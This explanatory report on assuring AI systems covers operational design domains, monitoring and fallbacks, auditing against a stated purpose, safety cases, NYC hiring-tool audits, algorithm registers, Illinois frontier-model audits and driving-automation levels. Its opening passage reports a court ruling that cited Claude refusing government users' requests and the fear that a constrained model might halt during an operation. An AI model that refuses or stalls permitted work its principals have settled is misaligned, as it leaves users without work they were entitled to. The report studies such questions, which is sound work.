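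The majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc noted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). A trained refusal can stop a model mid-operation but a contract term cannot, so the worry applies to the disputed clause only if Anthropic might train later versions to observe the same limits.

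Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed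 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

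## How operating conditions are bounded

An intended purpose specifies what a system is for, but not the conditions in which it is reliable. The hypothetical acne tool might choose creams well from photographs taken in a bright clinic and badly from ones taken under a yellow lamp, although both uses fit its purpose. Engineers call the stated conditions for which they design a system its operational design domain (ODD).

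The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from work on self-driving vehicles. Its standard definition is in J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the wording of an earlier edition of J3016, which defines an ODD as the conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent.

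Two driving systems can have very different ODDs. In an example from ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, a slow shuttle follows fixed city routes among pedestrians and cyclists, while another system needs a four-lane divided motorway and dry weather.

### Writing the limits down

The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets out how to describe an ODD for road vehicles and sorts conditions into three groups. The limits in the last column are hypothetical.

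| Group | What it covers | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads, junctions, roadworks and other things that stay in place, including traffic lights | No roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and data connections | Rain of up to 2 millimetres an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Own speed of up to 40 kilometres an hour |

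Each limit can include a condition, exclude one, or make one depend on another, for example by lowering the top speed in rain. The limits must be objective, so "light rain" would not be acceptable.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is designed for, while the standard calls the conditions where somebody plans to use it the target operational domain. If a city gets snow and the vehicle's ODD excludes snow, the operator needs a plan for snowy days. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover every condition that can occur where the vehicle is used, and tells designers to build in a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The standard does not cover how to monitor those conditions.

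In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give a much smaller example from industry. They work for the train maker Alstom and want the rail industry to use ODDs for all its AI. In their example, software looks for defects in photographs of welds, and experts have set three limits on the photographs. The last column adds one way a factory might check each limit.

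| Attribute | Permitted range | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the image | Within limits set by the experts | Average brightness of the pixels |
| Rotation of the part | −30° to +30° | Angle of a straight edge |
| Shift of the part in the image | Up to 5 millimetres | Distance from a fixed mark |

### From declaration to fallback

An ODD protects people only if something happens when conditions go outside it. For the weld inspector, the process has five steps:

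1. **Declare the conditions.** Experts list the attributes that matter and a permitted range for each.
2. **Test across them.** Engineers photograph sound and defective welds throughout the ranges, and some just outside them.
3. **Monitor.** During production, software measures the brightness, rotation and shift of every image.
4. **Detect an exit.** A part arrives rotated by 34°, and the software marks its image as outside the ODD.
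5. **Fall back.** The system withholds its verdict and sends the part to a human inspector.

Guidance from the University of York describes much the same process for vehicles. A vehicle that detects it has left its declared operating conditions must either hand control to a human driver or put itself into a state of minimum risk, for example by stopping. If its developers can't show that it is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to narrow the conditions.

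Unlike the weld, which can wait until an inspector is free, a child who may have sepsis needs prompt assessment. A hospital whose sepsis system withholds scores for unusual patients therefore needs a doctor on duty who can assess them without a score.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an AI system that puts itself into a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that hands over to an unreliable person. Bainbridge's account of operators who suddenly have to take over supports this argument. But it applies only where a safe state exists, and for the child with sepsis, doing nothing is dangerous too.

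### Why exits are hard to detect

A monitor can detect that a system has left its operating conditions only through something it measures. Suppose the factory changes its steel supplier, and the new steel is shinier. Every photograph still meets the limits on brightness, rotation and shift, but reflections now hide small cracks. Nobody listed the type of steel as an attribute because it never varied during testing.

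Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are more optimistic, and consider it feasible to detect when inputs differ from the training data, using statistical tests or measures of the model's uncertainty. They think the harder problem is what to do next, because retraining the model also means revising its ODD, which is slow and expensive. They are right about attributes that someone measures, and a statistical test might also detect the shiny steel. But such a test usually compares batches of images, so it could take hundreds of welds to detect the change, and by then the first cracked weld might already be in a train.

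Even when every attribute stays within its range, the combination may be one that nobody has tested. Suppose engineers divide brightness into five settings, rotation into seven and shift into six, which gives 210 combinations. If they start from a well-lit, centred part and vary one attribute at a time, they test only 16 of them. A dim image of a part rotated by 30° and shifted by 5 millimetres is inside the ODD, but the engineers have no evidence that the software works on it. They could test all 210 combinations, but six more attributes with five settings each would raise the number to about 3.3 million.

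A stricter monitor doesn't solve this. If it rejects everything unfamiliar, it sends people many cases the system could have handled, and they may start to dismiss its alarms without checking them.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts can often state a range for one attribute but not how several attributes interact. For example, a safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026) propose deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from records of conditions already known to belong inside it.

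In their method, each recorded condition *xᵢ* has an affinity with any new condition *x*. The affinity is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a single attribute, it is

αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *xᵢ*)² / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ is larger where records are close together and smaller for isolated ones. The method then combines the affinities of all *N* records:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

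A new condition is inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. Suppose the width is 5°, the threshold is 0.5, and the only records are of parts rotated by 10° and 20°. A part rotated by 15° has an affinity of about 0.61 with each record and 0.85 overall, so it is inside. A part rotated by 30° scores 0.14 and is outside. Because the score falls gradually, a monitor can warn an operator before conditions cross the threshold.

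The method offers two guarantees. Developers choose how often the monitor may wrongly reject a valid condition, say 10 percent of the time, and the method uses held-back records to set a threshold that keeps to that limit. If they also supply examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby affinities until it excludes every example.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, whose correct ODD they already knew. More than 99 percent of the conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the 10 percent setting, it accepted only 59 percent of the valid conditions for the vertical part of the system and 46 percent for the horizontal part. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee covers future conditions that resemble the records, and the test also included valid conditions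 that no recorded flight had come near.

They also compared their method with the simplest alternative, which draws the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the data. When they removed one region of the vertical data and declared it off limits, the simple shape accepted 55 percent of test points from that region, while their method accepted 4 percent. Giving their method examples from the region reduced this to 0.6 percent.

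Neither guarantee shows that conditions inside the ODD are safe. If the factory often inspected welds in poor light and missed cracks, its records would contain many dim images, and the method would count poor light as normal unless somebody labelled those images as outside the ODD. The method can also accept a dangerous condition that nobody supplied as an example. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the result as a supplement to expert knowledge and as one piece of evidence in a safety case, which is the wider argument that a system is acceptably safe.

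### Modelling how often conditions occur

An ODD lists permitted conditions without saying how common they are, yet a system's accuracy depends on that. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Two testers each use 1,000 pictures:

| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
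| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to Germany's dogs and cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers covered the whole ODD and calculated correctly, but neither result tells a German customer what to expect.

Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the description of the ODD. The developer states how common each condition is and how some depend on others, for instance that snow becomes more likely as the temperature falls. An algorithm then calculates how likely the combinations are. Testers draw cases at random in those proportions, so they can estimate how often the system fails without trying all 3.3 million combinations. The main example is software that detects obstacles on railway tracks.

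The approach also lets testers work out when they can stop. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 random tests without a failure. This guarantees the average failure rate at that confidence level, provided the stated probabilities are right. If a customer's mix of conditions differs, testers can reweight the results they already have. For example, a customer who photographs three dogs for every cat should expect an accuracy of 87.5 percent.

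However, software can perform well on average and still be dangerous in a particular condition. Suppose thick fog accounts for one case in 1,000, and the software misses every obstacle in fog but makes no other mistakes. It is right 99.9 percent of the time, and a random sample of 3,000 cases would contain only about three with fog. Anyone who cares about severe errors should test fog separately and either fix the software or exclude fog from the ODD.

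The model also needs to divide conditions finely enough that the software is about equally likely to fail on any case within a category. Wiesbrock concedes that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of how often conditions occur is better than none.

### Extending ODDs to general AI systems

A general-purpose model isn't limited to particular operating conditions, such as road types or weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that this makes its risks intractable to assess because it has too many possible uses. She proposed giving each use its own operational design domain (ODD) and risk assessment, much as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

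Her ODD has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. Assessors check each category and combination of categories for hazards, then rate each one by probability and severity. For a sepsis system on a children's ward, they would have to ask whether it works as well for disabled children as for other children, even if nobody had suspected a problem.

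This checklist is useful for finding risks, but less so for detecting when a system has left its operating conditions. A monitor can measure whether a weld has rotated too far, but many of Khlaaf's categories have no range to measure against. She also left open how to estimate the probability of each harm, which she called an unsolved problem for AI.

Khlaaf also objected to AI developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. In engineering, a system requirement describes what the system should do, and a safety requirement prevents it from harming others while doing it. For example, a system requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. Her matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than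 2 metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of cyclists would do what its developers intended and still be dangerous, even if it never left its ODD.

### AI agents in finance

Hsu and colleagues apply ODDs to AI agents at banks and insurers. An agent can act through other software, for example by sending a message or making a payment, so they combine the ODD with limits on its independence and its actions. They give the example of an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime:

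| Part of the claim | The agent's limits |
|---|---|
| Independence | Works through each alert by itself, but an analyst approves the outcome |
| ODD | Retail bank alerts about payments split to avoid reporting rules, or about money moved on rapidly |
| Permitted actions | Read case data, analyse it, draft a report and recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, report to a regulator, freeze an account or contact a customer |
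| Controls | Read-only access to customer data and a record of the evidence used |

The bank then claims that the agent is reliable within these limits, and only for a month or until something important changes, such as the model. The claim about independence fails if the records show analysts approving everything by reflex.

An agent that receives a request outside its ODD should stop, refuse or pass it to a person. This is simple when somebody asks a market research agent to handle a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral. It is much harder for the agent that examines alerts, because its ODD excludes terrorist financing. A customer who splits up payments might be evading reporting rules, financing terrorism or both, and the agent may have to investigate before it can tell whether the case is inside its ODD, even though the ODD is meant to limit what it investigates.

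Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses in finance and expect the list to grow. Their proposal is a working draft, and they do not yet know whether two banks would describe the same agent the same way.

### When nobody can list the conditions

Military command is an even harder setting. In June 2026 the US defence department launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to assess how much confidence such testing can justify. It concludes that the evidence can't support broad claims about how these systems behave, but might support narrower ones as methods improve. One such claim is that an agent can be trusted in a particular role and context,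 much as a vehicle can be trusted within its operational design domain (ODD).

They raise a serious objection to their own suggestion. Engineers can describe driving conditions fairly well in terms of weather, roads and speeds, but an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody planned for. This also undermines Wiesbrock's approach, because a condition that was rare in peacetime becomes common once an enemy discovers that the system fails in it. The agents add to the problem because they choose which sources to consult while they work, and military staff may connect new tools after testing, so even the people who run an agent may not know in advance what information it will receive.

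One response is to limit what the system can do instead of the conditions it may meet. For example, a bank can withhold the password an agent would need to move money, which works under any conditions. Richard and colleagues propose checking high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect. They infer the problems mainly from the properties of agents and of existing tests, and did not test deployed systems.

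Limits on actions are not enough when the same action can be harmless or disastrous. In one of their scenarios, an agent recommends moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other protects the main force, and moving it an hour before an attack would leave that force exposed. A rule on whether the agent may reassign units would either allow both moves or block both. To block only the dangerous one, the rule would have to refer to consequences, as Khlaaf's limit on forcing others to brake does. A car can estimate how hard a cyclist behind it must brake, but an agent that misunderstands the battle may also misjudge which unit the main force needs.

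## How a system is audited against its stated purpose

Suppose that clinics have used the hypothetical acne tool for a year, and a health service now wants to audit it. Its specification limits it to suggesting creams and gels for patients aged 12 to 40 whom a clinician has examined. An auditor who checks the tool against that purpose has four questions to answer:

| Question | Main evidence | Who can usually obtain it |
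|---|---|---|
| Is the stated purpose legitimate and precise? | Specification, instructions, advertising, contracts and the relevant law | Anyone, if the documents are public; otherwise the provider, its customers and regulators |
| Does the system achieve it? | Tests on new cases, and records of what happened to patients | Provider, deployer and hired auditors; outsiders only if they can send the system inputs |
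| Do people use the system only for that purpose? | Logs of users, inputs and outputs; interviews | The deployer, and anyone the deployer or the law lets in |
| Does the human role work as described? | Seeded errors, time spent on each case, observation and interviews | The deployer, and anyone the deployer or the law lets in |

A good answer to one question doesn't imply a good answer to the others. For example, the tool might choose creams well in clinics where nobody examines patients any more.

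Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by how much of a system they can see. A company's own staff can inspect everything, including the training data, but they often have the most to lose from a bad audit result. Hired auditors typically get documents and controlled tests, and regulators get at least that much. Researchers, journalists and users can only compare inputs with outputs.

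That ranking applies to the software but not to how people use it. The acne tool's provider may never learn whether a nurse examined anyone, while a clinic manager can find out by sitting in on a few appointments. Vadlamani and colleagues add that there are no good benchmarks for auditing how people respond to AI and that it is unclear where to start. Auditors could start with seeded errors, at least for people who review scans or files.

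### Criteria that a system can fail

An auditor can't check whether a system is fair until somebody defines "fair". In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point to a later analysis that confirmed both claims. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards. A court therefore has to choose between them, and an auditor who makes that choice without saying so is setting policy for the court.

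Even when a risk is well defined, an auditor must decide what test result counts as a pass. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how their audit firm, Eticas, grades a named risk. Their example uses published tests of how often a 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed an email address that someone had entered earlier. The model never did so when simply asked. After the testers showed it one example of a model revealing an address, it did so 51 percent of the time, and after three examples, 84 percent.

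The firm converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades the model on the worst one. The three severities were 1, 4 and 5, so the model got an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the rates to 45 percent would have hidden that the model rarely leaked data in response to a simple request but often did under slight pressure. The grade also depends on the firm's thresholds. Severity 5 starts at 60 percent for this kind of leak, but at 30 percent for personal data that a model has memorised in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these thresholds a first attempt. They keep most of the firm's other thresholds private, so an outsider can dispute this E but not most of the firm's other grades.

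For the acne tool, the provider should define an "unsafe suggestion" before the test. Otherwise it can argue about each bad result afterwards.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Part of a safety case for the acne tool might look like this:

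| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When clinicians follow the specification, fewer than 1 in 1,000 suggestions are unsafe |
| Argument | The tool made no unsafe suggestions in a large test, and the test patients resembled those in the clinics |
| Evidence | Dermatologists reviewed the suggestions for 3,000 patients and judged none of them unsafe |
| Assumption | The clinics' patients really have acne |

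If the assumption is wrong, the claim could be false. Suppose the researchers tested only patients whose acne a dermatologist had confirmed, but family doctors make the diagnosis in the clinics. If the family doctors mistake another disease for acne in one patient in 100, and half of the resulting suggestions are unsafe, the rate of unsafe suggestions is 5 in 1,000. That is five times the limit in the claim, even though all the evidence is true. The provider could repeat the test with patients diagnosed by family doctors, or narrow the claim to patients whose acne a dermatologist has confirmed.

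People can write a safety case without testing the assumptions behind it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. An auditor should therefore try to disprove the claims in a safety case instead of checking that every section is filled in.

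### How many clean trials are enough?

The figure of 3,000 patients comes from the rule of three. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

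*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 suggestions came from 300 patients whom the clinics photographed ten times each, and the tool handles all ten sets alike, there are only 300 independent trials and the limit is 1 percent. An update can also make the evidence obsolete, because the clean record applies only to the version that was tested. The auditor, not the provider, should draw the cases. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, passed their emissions tests because their software detected when the cars were being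 tested.

Khlaaf objects to assessing software with methods designed for random failures. A hardware part may fail by chance, but a software flaw causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. The rule of three still applies because the randomness comes from which patients arrive at the clinic, not from the software. But the objection does show why 3,000 clean trials cannot replace studying the design. The trials put an upper bound on the estimated rate at which a hidden flaw causes harm, but they don't identify the flaw.

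The limit also applies only to the conditions from which the auditor drew the trials. Suppose clinicians start using the tool for patients over 40, who then make up a tenth of all uses. The trials included nobody over 40, so the failure rate for that group could be from 0 to 100 percent. The highest plausible rate across all uses is now 0.9 × 0.1 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent, or about 10 percent. Another million trials on younger patients, all without a failure, would hardly lower it.

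### How scope creep appears in the logs

Auditors can use logs to detect scope creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes, people or conditions beyond those stated. The clearest sign is a new group of users. Suppose a tool is specified for family doctors and nurses, who make every request in January. If pharmacists make 15 percent of requests by December, they are using it outside its specification. They may use it well, but nobody has tested that. The provider should test their use of it and then either add them to the specification or block their access.

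Another sign is inputs outside the declared range. If the tool rejects such inputs, its log will show more rejections, but users may learn to enter false values that it accepts. For example, if the upper age limit is 40 and clinicians enter a false age for older patients, the log will contain no one over 40 but suspiciously many people aged exactly 40, and an auditor who only counted entries outside the range would find none.

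The hardest sign to spot is someone reusing an output for another decision. Suppose an insurer obtains the tool's suggestions and refuses to pay for a specialist when the tool has suggested a mild cream. The tool's log might contain only a routine data export. To discover the refusals, the auditor would have to follow the data into the insurer's system or interview the insurer's staff.

COMPAS is a documented case of this kind of reuse. Its developers designed it to help prison and probation services decide on treatment and supervision, but judges began to see its scores at sentencing. In Wisconsin in 2013, according to ProPublica, a judge rejected a plea deal that would have given Paul Zilly a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge cited Zilly's bad risk scores and sentenced him to two years in state prison. One of the tool's creators then testified that he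 had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have chosen that length without the scores.

A test of how accurately COMPAS predicted new crimes would not have detected this problem. A high score may be a good reason to supervise someone closely, but it doesn't determine how long a sentence the person deserves. In 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consider the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits. Judges can learn the tool's original purpose from the warning, but it doesn't show whether they ignored the score when making those decisions.

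### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of AI used in decisions about people's livelihoods. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Each year an independent auditor must calculate how often the tool favours people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

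The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. This test is close to the line between augmentation and replacement, but each employer decides which side it is on. A company that gives its interviews slightly more weight than the score needs no audit. If a company has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it broke the law or was exempt, which researchers have called "null compliance".

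Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent well over a year searching for published audits because the city kept no central collection. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, but the law sets no pass mark, so these employers could keep using their tools.

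Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40 of 150 and their ratio 0.53. If all 50 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under similarly extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

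Some audits contained little evidence about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, although one may set a much higher cut-off score than another. Auditors may also use test data when there are too few real records, and in at least one audit the test data were scores from a random number generator.

The law's more basic weakness is that it addresses a side effect of the tool and not its purpose. The required figures don't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, whether the employer also uses the scores for something else, or whether recruiters still use their own judgement. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample.

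### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems, according to DLA Piper.

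Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two complaints about such tools in the two years examined. Lost calls can't fully explain this, because even if three-quarters of complaints were lost, there would have been only about eight in total, in a city with millions of workers. A likelier explanation is that rejected applicants seldom know enough about a tool to complain about it. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore miss most violations.

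In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had warned the city council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. It also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools now.

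### Public registers of government algorithms

A public register gives outsiders a stated purpose to check a system against. If a city registers an algorithm as a way to schedule inspections, but then cites it in a letter to a resident as the reason for stopping a benefit, the resident's lawyer can point to the difference.

The Netherlands set up a national Algorithm Register after a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of childcare benefit fraud. Algorithms had played a central part in choosing whom to suspect, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). By June 2026 the register held 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations, up from 1,034 a year earlier.

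The Dutch register is growing quickly but was far from complete when the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their AI in 2024. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5 percent were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Not every system had to be registered, and 167 were still experiments. But a spokesman for the court saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a lower classification means fewer duties. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for compulsory registration by government bodies. It was still concerned in March 2026, when it said that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

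An entry may also omit the information an auditor most needs. One entry in the Algorithm Register has a blank impact assessment field, even though the algorithm is in use and its owner classes it as "impactful".

New York City has a similar problem with its agencies, which report their own AI tools. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still lacks a complete inventory three years after the comptroller first criticised its approach. A new office to assess these tools and take complaints from the public was due by June, but by August the city had announced only that it had budgeted for six posts.

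### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

The usual objection to audits is that the company under audit pays for them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Gerchick and colleagues found one firm that marked hiring tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. An employer whose tool failed might have dropped it and published nothing, so this doesn't prove the firm was lenient. Either way, published audits are a poor guide to how often tools fail.

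A stricter arrangement will apply in Illinois, where on 6 July 2026 the governor signed the first US state law to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that similar proposals were dropped from the California and New York laws. The audit requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

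Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods and conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to bias the audit, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Having the state assign auditors would solve this problem.

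Auditors need competence as well as independence. New York City's department had no client to please, but it found only one problem where the comptroller found at least 17. The Illinois law also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of such models. Few auditors may qualify at first, and MultiState describes the delay until 2028 as time to build expertise.

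Another objection is that a company can describe its purpose so vaguely that no audit could find a failure. The Illinois law only partly solves this problem. Developers must write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they did. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets the thresholds, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. Developers must also publish each new model's intended uses. The auditor can check that they did, but the law doesn't require a test of whether the model is fit for those uses. An auditor can at least report that a vague purpose is untestable, and a hospital or court could refuse to buy any system with such a report.

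The last common objection is that companies won't let auditors see enough. In Illinois, the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. One auditor can work under these restrictions, but they make it difficult for anyone else to check the auditor's conclusions. The developer also may not have the records that matter most to a patient or defendant. For example, if hospital staff began to use a letter-writing tool for triage, the evidence would be in the hospital's logs, not the model developer's.

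The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a model contributed to 1,000 wrongful refusals of treatment, one patient at a time, the auditor would not have to examine those errors.

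## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Some cars on public roads assist a driver who must keep watching, while others carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. SAE International, whose standard defines the operational design domain (ODD), sorts driving automation into six levels based on who has to watch the road and who has to respond when the system can't handle a situation.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system can't cope |
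|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, possibly with no warning |
| 3 | Drives in stated conditions | System | Person in the driver's seat, when asked |
| 4 | Drives in stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | System | System |

Level 3 cars are very rare and level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund to research crashes.

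A system that could drive for weeks without help is still level 2 if the manufacturer expects the driver to keep watching, because the level doesn't measure how well a car drives.

Level 2 augments the driver, who supervises the system and is supposed to have the final say on every manoeuvre. A driver who looks down at a phone lets the system replace their judgement, which it was not designed to do. Level 4 replaces the driver, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle. Level 3 also replaces the driver, but hands control back at short notice.

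In automatic emergency braking, the machine monitors the person, as Fitts recommended. The driverless taxi company Waymo cites research in which this braking roughly halved rear-end crashes. With Level 2 systems, the person monitors the machine instead. IIHS reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that these systems prevent crashes. It also warns that drivers' attention wanes and that many trust the technology too much.

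### Handing control back

How quickly people can take over depends on what they were doing and on what counts as taking over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and reported that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over in non-urgent conditions, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

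Those slow drivers may have taken longer because they had the time. But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one, since a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

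An earlier UN regulation on level 3 motorway systems normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins stopping by itself. That is plenty for the average driver but not for the slowest. If a fleet hands over control 100,000 times a year and the driver responds too slowly in 1 percent of cases, the cars must stop safely by themselves 1,000 times. A level 3 car therefore needs much of the ability that would make it a level 4 car, and it relies less on the driver as it gets better at stopping safely.

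The driver of a level 2 car may not get even ten seconds' warning. If the system mistakes a lorry for open sky, it detects no hazard that would trigger an alert.

### Tesla's Autopilot

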